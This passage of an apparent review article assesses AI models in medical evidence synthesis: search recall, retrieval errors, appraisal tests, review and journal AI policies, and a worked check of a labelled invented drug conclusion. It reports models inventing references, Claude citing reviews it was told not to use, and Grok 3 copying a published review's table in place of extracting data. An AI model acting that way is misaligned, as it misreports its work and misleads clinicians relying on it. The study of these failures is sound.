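Twenty logs are enough to show that these failures happen, but too few to measure how much each one lowers the scores. False sentences are also easier to spot in a log than missing trials, so the count may understate how often the search failed.

### OpenEvidence and Google's AI answers

Jung and colleagues asked the same 268 questions of three products that clinicians and the public already use. OpenEvidence is a service for clinicians that reports more than 200 million consultations. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears above search results, and Google AI Mode is a separate conversational search.

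| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did slightly better than o3-deep-research, which scored 0.508 with unrestricted search. The team could not apply the clean-room filter to these products, so OpenEvidence may have scored higher because it found Cochrane reviews more often, synthesized the evidence better, or both. Finding the review is a good method for a clinician who only wants the right answer, but it helps less on questions that no recent review has covered.

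The Cochrane review was on the web, but the audit doesn't establish that the Google products retrieved it for each question. Jung and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the availability of the review's answer that the products fail at synthesis.

The contradiction rates also depend on the language model that judged the facts, GPT-5.4-mini. On a sample of facts, it agreed with individual doctors about 70% of the time, roughly as often as two doctors agreed with each other. OpenEvidence's answers contained about 30 facts each, and the model marked 3% of them as contradicted. If it wrongly marked 1% of facts as contradicted, about a quarter of the answers would contain at least one such error (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). The true share of answers with a contradiction could therefore be well below half, although the model may also have missed some contradictions.

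### Which trials chatbots find

A model can only weigh the trials it has found. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots with web search for the primary studies on 20 questions from Cochrane reviews published in mid-2026. They posed each question as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, four times each, and compared the studies in the answers with the 442 that Cochrane's reviewers had included.

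| Chatbot (July 2026) | Studies cited per answer | Share of Cochrane's studies found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% |

Fabricated references were rare (23, all from Claude), a large improvement on closed-book models, but the reference lists were far from complete. A single answer contained 39% of Cochrane's studies on average, and all 720 answers together contained 74%, leaving out 114 studies. Asking as a researcher instead of a patient raised the average per answer from 36% to 43%.

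Repeating a question could also change which studies appeared in the answer. For each pair of answers a chatbot gave to the same prompt, the team divided the number of Cochrane studies in both answers by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.80 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Gemini, so a clinician who asked Gemini twice would see noticeably different sets of trials.

The chatbots were more likely to find large trials than small ones. When the number of participants doubled, the odds that a study appeared in at least one answer rose by 50%, after the team adjusted for the study's age, citations and whether it was free to read. The odds for a trial of 800 people were therefore about 3.4 times those for a trial of 100 (1.5³).

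This preference makes the low recall less damaging than it looks, because large trials carry more weight in a meta-analysis. If a Cochrane review included two trials of 1,000 patients and eight of 100, a chatbot that found only the two large ones would have a recall of 20% but would cover 71% of the patients. The small trials could still matter, for instance if they were the only ones in children. Reviewers also compare small trials with large ones to check for publication bias, which they can't do if most of the small ones are missing.

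Liu and colleagues told the chatbots not to use reviews, but Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers, and 11 of these named the review the team used as its reference. The other two chatbots mentioned none, but they might have consulted reviews without saying so. The recall figures may therefore be higher than the chatbots would achieve by searching for trials alone.

### When search makes answers worse

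Extra documents can also cause errors that a model would not have made without them. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts checked the statements in two models' answers, and both models made more factual errors when given retrieved passages. The experts separated statements that cited a relevant passage from those that cited an irrelevant one, because retrieval often returns text that resembles the question without answering it.

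*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), by a different team from Wang and Chen, used three sets of multiple-choice questions to compare answers from memory, answers based on passages from a fixed medical library, and answers based on a live web search. The table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025.

| Questions | Memory | Library | Web search | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
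| US licensing exam (MedQA) | 92.4% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| Specialist exams (NEJM-QA) | 84.1% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 79.4% | 82.0% | 77.8% | 81.6% |

Web search lowered accuracy on all three sets. With it, o3-mini answered about 38 fewer of the 655 specialist questions correctly than it did from memory. The library helped only on PubMedQA, whose questions come from published abstracts, so a search could find the relevant document. The exam questions cover established knowledge that the model had mostly learned already. It answered more of them right than wrong from memory, so retrieval could introduce more errors than it could correct.

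Neither memory nor retrieved text deserves automatic trust. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the two conflicted in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%. Always following the retrieved text would therefore beat always following memory by only one percentage point:

0.192 × (0.526 − 0.474) ≈ 0.01

Choosing correctly every time would beat either policy by nine or ten points. CLEAR, the team's own system, tries to do this by generating one answer from memory, one from the library and one from the web, then having the model compare them. If memory and the library agree, a web result can override them only if it comes from a credible source and directly addresses the question. If the conflict remains, the system runs another search on the disputed point.

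Across the three sets, o3-mini gained less than one point over answering from memory. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B gained more, rising from 66.6% to 73.7% on the specialist exams. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242. Comparing sources can help, but it requires judgement about evidence that the models often lack.

### The same studies the reviewers used

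Researchers can eliminate search failures by giving the model the right studies. *MedMeta* (2026) used 81 medical meta-analyses to compare conclusions that models wrote from memory with conclusions they wrote from the underlying studies. Supplying the studies clearly and consistently improved the conclusions across models, but even with the studies, the best model scored only 3.17 out of 5.

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence, a test that pairs 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews with the studies behind each answer. A typical question asks whether closing a hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do, and the model receives the three trials that the reviewers used. The model chooses among "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". Annotators kept a question only if studies with usable results made up at least 75% of the weight in the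 reviewers' analysis.

In the May 2025 version, which covered 24 models, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Always answering "no difference" would have scored about 33%. Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better, and extra training on medical text usually made results worse. The version that Polzak and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 covers 25 models and reaches the same conclusions.

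Accuracy rose with the certainty that Cochrane's reviewers had assigned to the evidence and with agreement between the studies. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study pointed to the reviewers' answer and on 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models take studies at face value, while experts discount the weak ones. Prompting the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence did not change the pattern.

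However, the gap between 92% and 41% is partly a result of the method. The team decided whether a study agreed with the reviewers by giving that study alone to DeepSeek V3 and checking its answer. For a question with only one study, this is almost the same test as the main one, so DeepSeek V3 was bound to do well when the study "agreed" and badly when it did not. The 41% can even count in the model's favour, because in many of those cases it must have combined several studies to reach an answer that none of them had led to alone.

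Polzak and colleagues also gave the models less information than the reviewers had. Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, so the models got abstracts for the rest. An abstract may not mention that the investigators lost contact with a third of the patients, and a model can't discount a trial for a flaw missing from the text it is given. The team did not give people the same abstracts, so it is unclear how sceptical an expert reading them would have been.

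Despite these reservations, the results suggest that missing papers cause much, but not all, of the error. Models do much better when they have the right studies, and their remaining mistakes cluster where the evidence is weak or conflicting, which is also where readers most need a careful conclusion.

Supplying the studies also makes the remaining errors easier to catch, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. If a model leaves "may" out of its conclusion about drug A, a reader can check the trial report and see that the claim is too strong.

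### Trials of cocaine and SIM cards

Mo and colleagues tested scepticism more directly by altering the MedEvidence trials. They replaced the treatment in both the questions and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unsuitable real treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, and kept all the numbers the same.

Supplying the trials made the nine models match Cochrane's answers more often when the treatments were the original ones, but the models mostly gave the same answers as before when the treatments were altered. Asking them to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped somewhat, but even then the altered treatments raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

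The models sometimes noted the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that a trial might be unreliable because cocaine would not be part of a treatment for HIV. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean some kind of flat, absorbable material. But a third calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group without comment. *MedMeta* likewise found that every model it tested built false evidence into a coherent conclusion instead of rejecting it.

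There is a case for this behaviour, because people supply studies to get an answer based on them. A model that rejected studies whenever they conflicted with its training would be useless for new findings. A new drug's name is as unfamiliar as the made-up words, and it is reasonable to accept a well-reported trial of a new drug. But a clinician would want to find the error in a report that heroin improved patients' health. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the documents they receive, and do not claim to know where the limit should be.

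The experiment also tests common sense more than appraisal. Reviewers mark a trial down because the groups differed at the start or too few people died to give a precise result. They rarely have to reject one because the treatment is absurd. A test closer to their work would keep drug A's name, change the report to say that investigators lost contact with half the patients, and check whether the model became less certain.

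## What the findings mean for evidence-based medicine

Deciding how much weight a flawed trial deserves is part of appraisal, the third of the five steps that medical schools teach as evidence-based practice. A clinician asks an answerable question, acquires the best available evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient, and assesses how well the process worked. For a patient with pneumonia, that could mean asking whether drug A lowers the risk of dying, finding the Cochrane review, noticing that it is based on 45 deaths, and deciding with the patient whether an uncertain benefit is worth the side effects. The clinician would later review how the patient did and whether the search had missed anything.

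Few clinicians have time for all of this, so they often rely on systematic reviews for the second and third steps. A closed-book conclusion also gives them an answer to apply, but nobody has acquired or appraised any studies for it. The fifth step is harder too, because if the advice turns out to be wrong, there is no search or appraisal to check for the mistake.

### What the missing steps provide

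A published search strategy lets another team repeat the search and find the same records, plus any newer ones. Asking a model the same question again shows only whether its answer is stable, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A risk-of-bias judgement gives a reason to trust a trial less, and readers who know the trial better than the reviewers did can dispute that reason.

Published records and a responsible author also help when people make the mistakes. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed studies of AI in review work and chose not to use AI themselves. They report screening 3,071 records and excluding 2,971, which should leave 100 to read in full, but they report 131. The other 31 may have come from a separate search through citations. To find out, readers can check the search strings and the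 list of excluded studies, or write to the corresponding author. Galactica's text on acupuncture had a similar discrepancy, but it had no list of articles, and its investigators did not exist.

### What review organisations require

Cochrane published a joint position on AI in November 2025 with three similar organisations: the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain accountable for the content, including anything a model wrote.

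Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The statement's examples include ratings of certainty, summaries of the overall strength of the evidence, implications for practice or research, and plain-language summaries. Authors would therefore have to declare using a model to draft the Authors' Conclusions, but generally not using one to correct spelling. The declaration should name the tool, its version and the date, explain what the authors used it for and why that was justified, and describe its limitations and any steps they took to verify its output. Authors should make these decisions while writing the protocol, before they have any results.

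The statement does not specifically address closed-book drafting, but such a draft seems unlikely to meet the main condition. GPT-5 gave the wrong verdict on about a third of Cochrane questions without papers, so an author would have little evidence that the method was sound.

The joint position supports RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations from an international group of more than 30 authors. According to slides on the website of the US National Academies, the group began with an online survey, posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in 2025. The third paper is about choosing tools. Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, explains that it sorts uses of AI into five categories:

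- acceptable
- acceptable if people verify the output
- acceptable if the authors validate the tool within their own review
- exploratory and supplementary
- not acceptable

In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz say that people should verify text drafted by AI, which means checking the output itself. They say that AI tools used for screening, data extraction and quality assessment need validation, which means testing beforehand whether the tool performs well enough on the review in question.

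*Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, gives a stricter reading of RAISE. It says RAISE recommends against using AI to interpret results or summarise across studies, and classes language models as "not acceptable" for pooling results. The company warns that this is only its own interpretation. The two accounts are compatible if "text drafting" means putting into words what the reviewers have already worked out. A closed-book conclusion goes further, because the model also supplies the interpretation and often a pooled number.

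Reviewers have not yet agreed how good an AI tool must be. Cochrane had to set its own limits for CESAR, a project testing AI tools in about 15 review updates. For example, it will stop using a data extraction tool if more than 3% of the extracted data contain major errors. There is no such limit for drafted conclusions. When GPT-5.1 had no tools, it contradicted the expert review in 3.9% of its facts. That would exceed the data extraction limit if every contradiction counted as a major error, but many may be minor.

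### How good is the evidence that these tools work?

Authors who want to justify using a model need studies of its performance. Clark and colleagues found 19 such studies up to January 2025. In the median result, generative AI missed 91% of the relevant studies when searching, wrongly excluded 28% of them when screening, extracted 14% of the data incorrectly and got 27% of the risk-of-bias judgements wrong.

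These figures became outdated quickly. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked several models in February and April 2025 to find the 18 studies in their own review of a prostate cancer treatment. In February, Gemini 2.0 found none of the 18 and invented 30 papers. In April, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 and invented none. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not attempt the search in either round, citing its lack of access to PubMed. That was the right response from a model without a search tool. A closed-book conclusion is useful only if the model can also detect when it lacks the evidence.

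Clark and colleagues also doubted the studies themselves, because many tested a model on a single review or a convenient selection, and some investigators already knew the correct answers or adjusted their prompts during the test. In a much larger 2026 appraisal, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found similar weaknesses in 229 studies that tested models on 440 review tasks, such as screening and data extraction. On average, the studies scored 0.52 out of 1 for complete reporting, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol.

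The investigators reported locking the test set before refining their prompts for only one of the 440 tasks (0.2%). Investigators lock a test set by not looking at its results until they have settled on a prompt. Otherwise, they may choose a prompt that suits those particular test cases.

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 abstracts, and each prompt would be right 80% of the time in the long run. With 100 abstracts, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

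80% + 1.87 × 4% ≈ 87%

A team that reported only its best prompt would therefore overstate its accuracy by about seven points, though probably by less in practice, because prompts tend to fail on the same difficult abstracts. Some teams may also have locked their test sets without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which ones. And nearly half the tasks came with a claim, usually qualified, that the model was ready for practical use.

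A model can also score well because it has already seen the answers. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare this to a student who scores 95% after getting the exam paper a week early. In Sollini and colleagues' test of data extraction, Grok 3 was supposed to produce a table from 18 papers, but it found the team's published review on the web and returned the table from that. The team recognized its own table and gave Grok no score.

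Leakage also affects closed-book tests, because most of them use published Cochrane reviews as the answer key, and many of those reviews were online before the models' training ended. The scores therefore partly reflect memorization of those reviews, and a model would probably do worse on a question that nobody has reviewed.

### What journals require

In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) announced a new section on AI in its recommendations for medical journals. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and to review the output carefully. They may not list a chatbot as an author, since it cannot take responsibility for the work. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

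The section also says that "referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is not acceptable". An author who uses a chatbot's sentence "Drug A reduces deaths" has to cite a trial or review that shows it, not the chatbot. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* likewise makes people responsible for citing appropriate sources. Under these rules, authors can use a closed-book conclusion as a draft but not as evidence.

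In an interview with 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, the Lancet's deputy editor, Sabine Kleinert, explained how its journals treat invented references. She said authors are responsible for the accuracy of their papers, including the references. If the editors find invented references or improper, undeclared AI use, they reject the paper, even if they have already begun to accept it. Where the problem is common, they may contact the authors' institution and suggest better training. Kleinert said existing software cannot always detect a convincing fake, so the journals still depend on editors and peer reviewers.

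Editors disagree about what to do when an invented reference turns up after publication. In a commentary on the 2026 Lancet audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA journals, argued for retracting any paper that contains one. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough if a paper has one or two invented references that are incidental to its findings. He would retract papers whose conclusions depend on the invented references. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but the audit did not distinguish important references from incidental ones. A paper that took its conclusion from a chatbot would often meet Topaz's standard for retraction, because the invented studies would be the only support for that conclusion.

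Disclosure rules work only if authors follow them. RheumNow, a news site for rheumatologists, reports that very few authors disclose their use of AI, and that some avoid disclosing it because they fear editors will be biased against them. An editor who doesn't know that AI was used in a draft has no particular reason to check its conclusion against the trials.

### The case for using a draft anyway

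Some uses carry little risk. About half of the experts interviewed in 2023 thought a model could help with a first draft, and headings and templates are easy to check. A model can also reasonably write a plain-language version if the author supplies the finished review, because anyone can compare the two. But the model is then no longer working closed-book, and under the joint position the author must still declare its use.

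Review teams can also use a model's memory to find things to check. For example, the team reviewing drug A might learn from the model's output that they should look for kidney damage, or find a trial that their search missed. These leads may be wrong, but checking one takes only a few minutes and may prevent a serious gap in the review.

Screening offers a good comparison. In rapid reviews, often only one person reads each abstract, and Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single reader wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. They suggest using AI as a second reader. Even a poor one could help. If it missed 28% of relevant studies, the median in Clark and colleagues' review, and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, the two would both miss only

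0.13 × 0.28 ≈ 0.036

or about 4% of the studies, if the team kept every study that either of them selected. The price would be more irrelevant papers to read.

The case for closed-book conclusions is strongest for questions that no review covers. A Cochrane review takes years, and a clinician may have to decide within hours. Clinicians already answer many questions from memory and take colleagues' advice without asking for a literature search. A model has been trained on far more text than any colleague has read, so refusing to consult it could mean relying on a worse source.

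This is a fair objection to comparing models only with Cochrane reviewers. The large verdict tests did not compare models with busy clinicians answering from memory, which would be more relevant here. But models are likely to do worst on questions without a review. GPT-5 did worse on reviews with few citations and often failed to recognise that evidence was missing, whereas a good colleague may admit to never having seen such a case. If the clinician has internet access, a model with a search tool is a better choice, because even an incomplete list of trials gives them something to read.

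Using a model to write a full draft is harder to justify. Sollini and colleagues gave six models the 18 studies and the tables and figures from their own review. In April 2025, five of the six titles were judged fully appropriate, but none of the other sections were. The judges had co-written the study and compared the drafts with their own group's paper, which may have made them strict. The prompts were also deliberately simple. Newer models would probably write better drafts, but a closed-book model would have to write them without the studies or the tables.

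### Do people catch the errors?

All the rules depend on someone checking what the model wrote. Nobody seems to have directly tested how well people do this by giving clinicians or reviewers closed-book conclusions with known errors and counting how many errors they find. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with the existing Cochrane datasets, and its result would be very important for judging whether human oversight is enough.

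The indirect evidence is not very encouraging. Most of the unmatched references in bioRxiv preprints survived peer review, and Topaz missed such a reference when a chatbot added it to his own commentary. Sollini and colleagues mention an earlier study suggesting that abstracts with made-up data can fool inexperienced readers. Checking is difficult even with the right answer at hand. In Jung and colleagues' evaluation of drafted conclusions, two doctors judging individual facts agreed about 70% of the time.

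A short calculation shows how good a checker would have to be. At GPT-5.1's rate of 3.9%, a draft of 30 facts has about a 70% chance of containing at least one that contradicts the review. If a checker catches each contradiction with a probability of 80%, the chance that at least one gets through is still

1 − (1 − 0.039 × 0.2)³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The 80% is invented, and the calculation treats errors as independent. It also leaves out unsupported claims, which are far more common.

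A fluent draft may also make people worse at checking it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one sees. An author who first reads that drug A reduces deaths by 28% may then interpret the trial as confirming a benefit, while someone who started with the trial would have noticed the wide interval first. In the screening example, the benefit of a second reader also depends on the person and the AI making unrelated mistakes. A person who sees the AI's decision first and tends to accept it will miss many of the same studies.

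Cochrane already deals with a similar problem by having two people rate the certainty of the evidence independently. Authors who use a model could write down their own conclusion, including its number and certainty, before reading the model's draft. This precaution is plausible but has not been tested on drafted conclusions, and it removes much of the time saved.

### Checking a draft about drug A

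Suppose a closed-book model produced this invented conclusion:

> Adding drug A to usual care reduces deaths within 30 days among adults hospitalized with pneumonia (risk ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.89; five trials, 2,140 patients). The benefit is greatest in patients over 75. A 2019 trial found that drug A does not damage the kidneys.

The model also gave authors, a journal and a PubMed number for the 2019 trial. The risk ratio equals the geometric mean of its confidence limits, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal a problem.

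The checker first splits the text into claims that can be true or false on their own. The first sentence contains three: the drug reduces deaths, the reduction has a certain size, and the result comes from five trials. A checker who judged the sentence as a whole could easily approve all three because the direction of the effect looks right.

Next, the checker looks for the current systematic review. Its population, intervention, comparison and outcome must all match the question, since a review of drug A against placebo in outpatients would not settle this question. The checker also notes the date of the last search and looks for later trials, because a correct claim based on new evidence could otherwise look like an error. Here the invented review matches, and there are no newer trials.

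The checker then compares each claim with the review for direction, number and certainty.

| Claim in the draft | What the checker finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A reduces deaths | It "may reduce" deaths, with low certainty | Add "may" and the rating |
| Risk ratio 0.72 (0.58 to 0.89) | Risk ratio 0.80 (0.46 to 1.39) | Replace |
| Five trials, 2,140 patients | One trial, 400 patients | Replace |
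| Greatest benefit over 75 | No results by age | Delete |
| No kidney damage | No results on kidneys | Delete, and search for data |
| The 2019 trial | No such title; the PubMed number leads to a paper on asthma | Delete |

The discrepancy in the first row is the easiest to miss because both texts favour the drug. But the draft's interval excludes 1 and the review's does not, so a clinician relying on the draft could think the drug's benefit is established when it is still uncertain.

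To verify the reference, the checker searches for the exact title and checks whether the PubMed number leads to the same paper. A Google Scholar entry is not enough, since invented works can appear there too. If the trial had been real, the checker would still have to open the paper and find the result on kidney damage, which might concern a different dose or disease.

Finally, the checker deletes everything that cannot be traced to a source. Some of the deleted claims may be true. Older patients could really benefit more, but in a conclusion about evidence, a claim without any evidence has no place. What remains is:

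> Adding drug A to usual care may reduce deaths within 30 days among adults in hospital with pneumonia (risk ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.39; one trial, 400 patients; low-certainty evidence).

Every fact in this version comes from the review, and the checker could have copied them from it in a couple of minutes. At three minutes per claim, a draft with 30 claims would take an hour and a half to check. The draft helped only by mentioning kidney damage, which prompted the checker to look for data on a possible harm.

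Without a current review, the checker would have had to find the trials, extract the death counts and judge the risk of bias before keeping the draft's first sentence. A clinician without time for that could still remove the numbers and the reference from the draft and turn the rest into questions for a librarian or a specialist.
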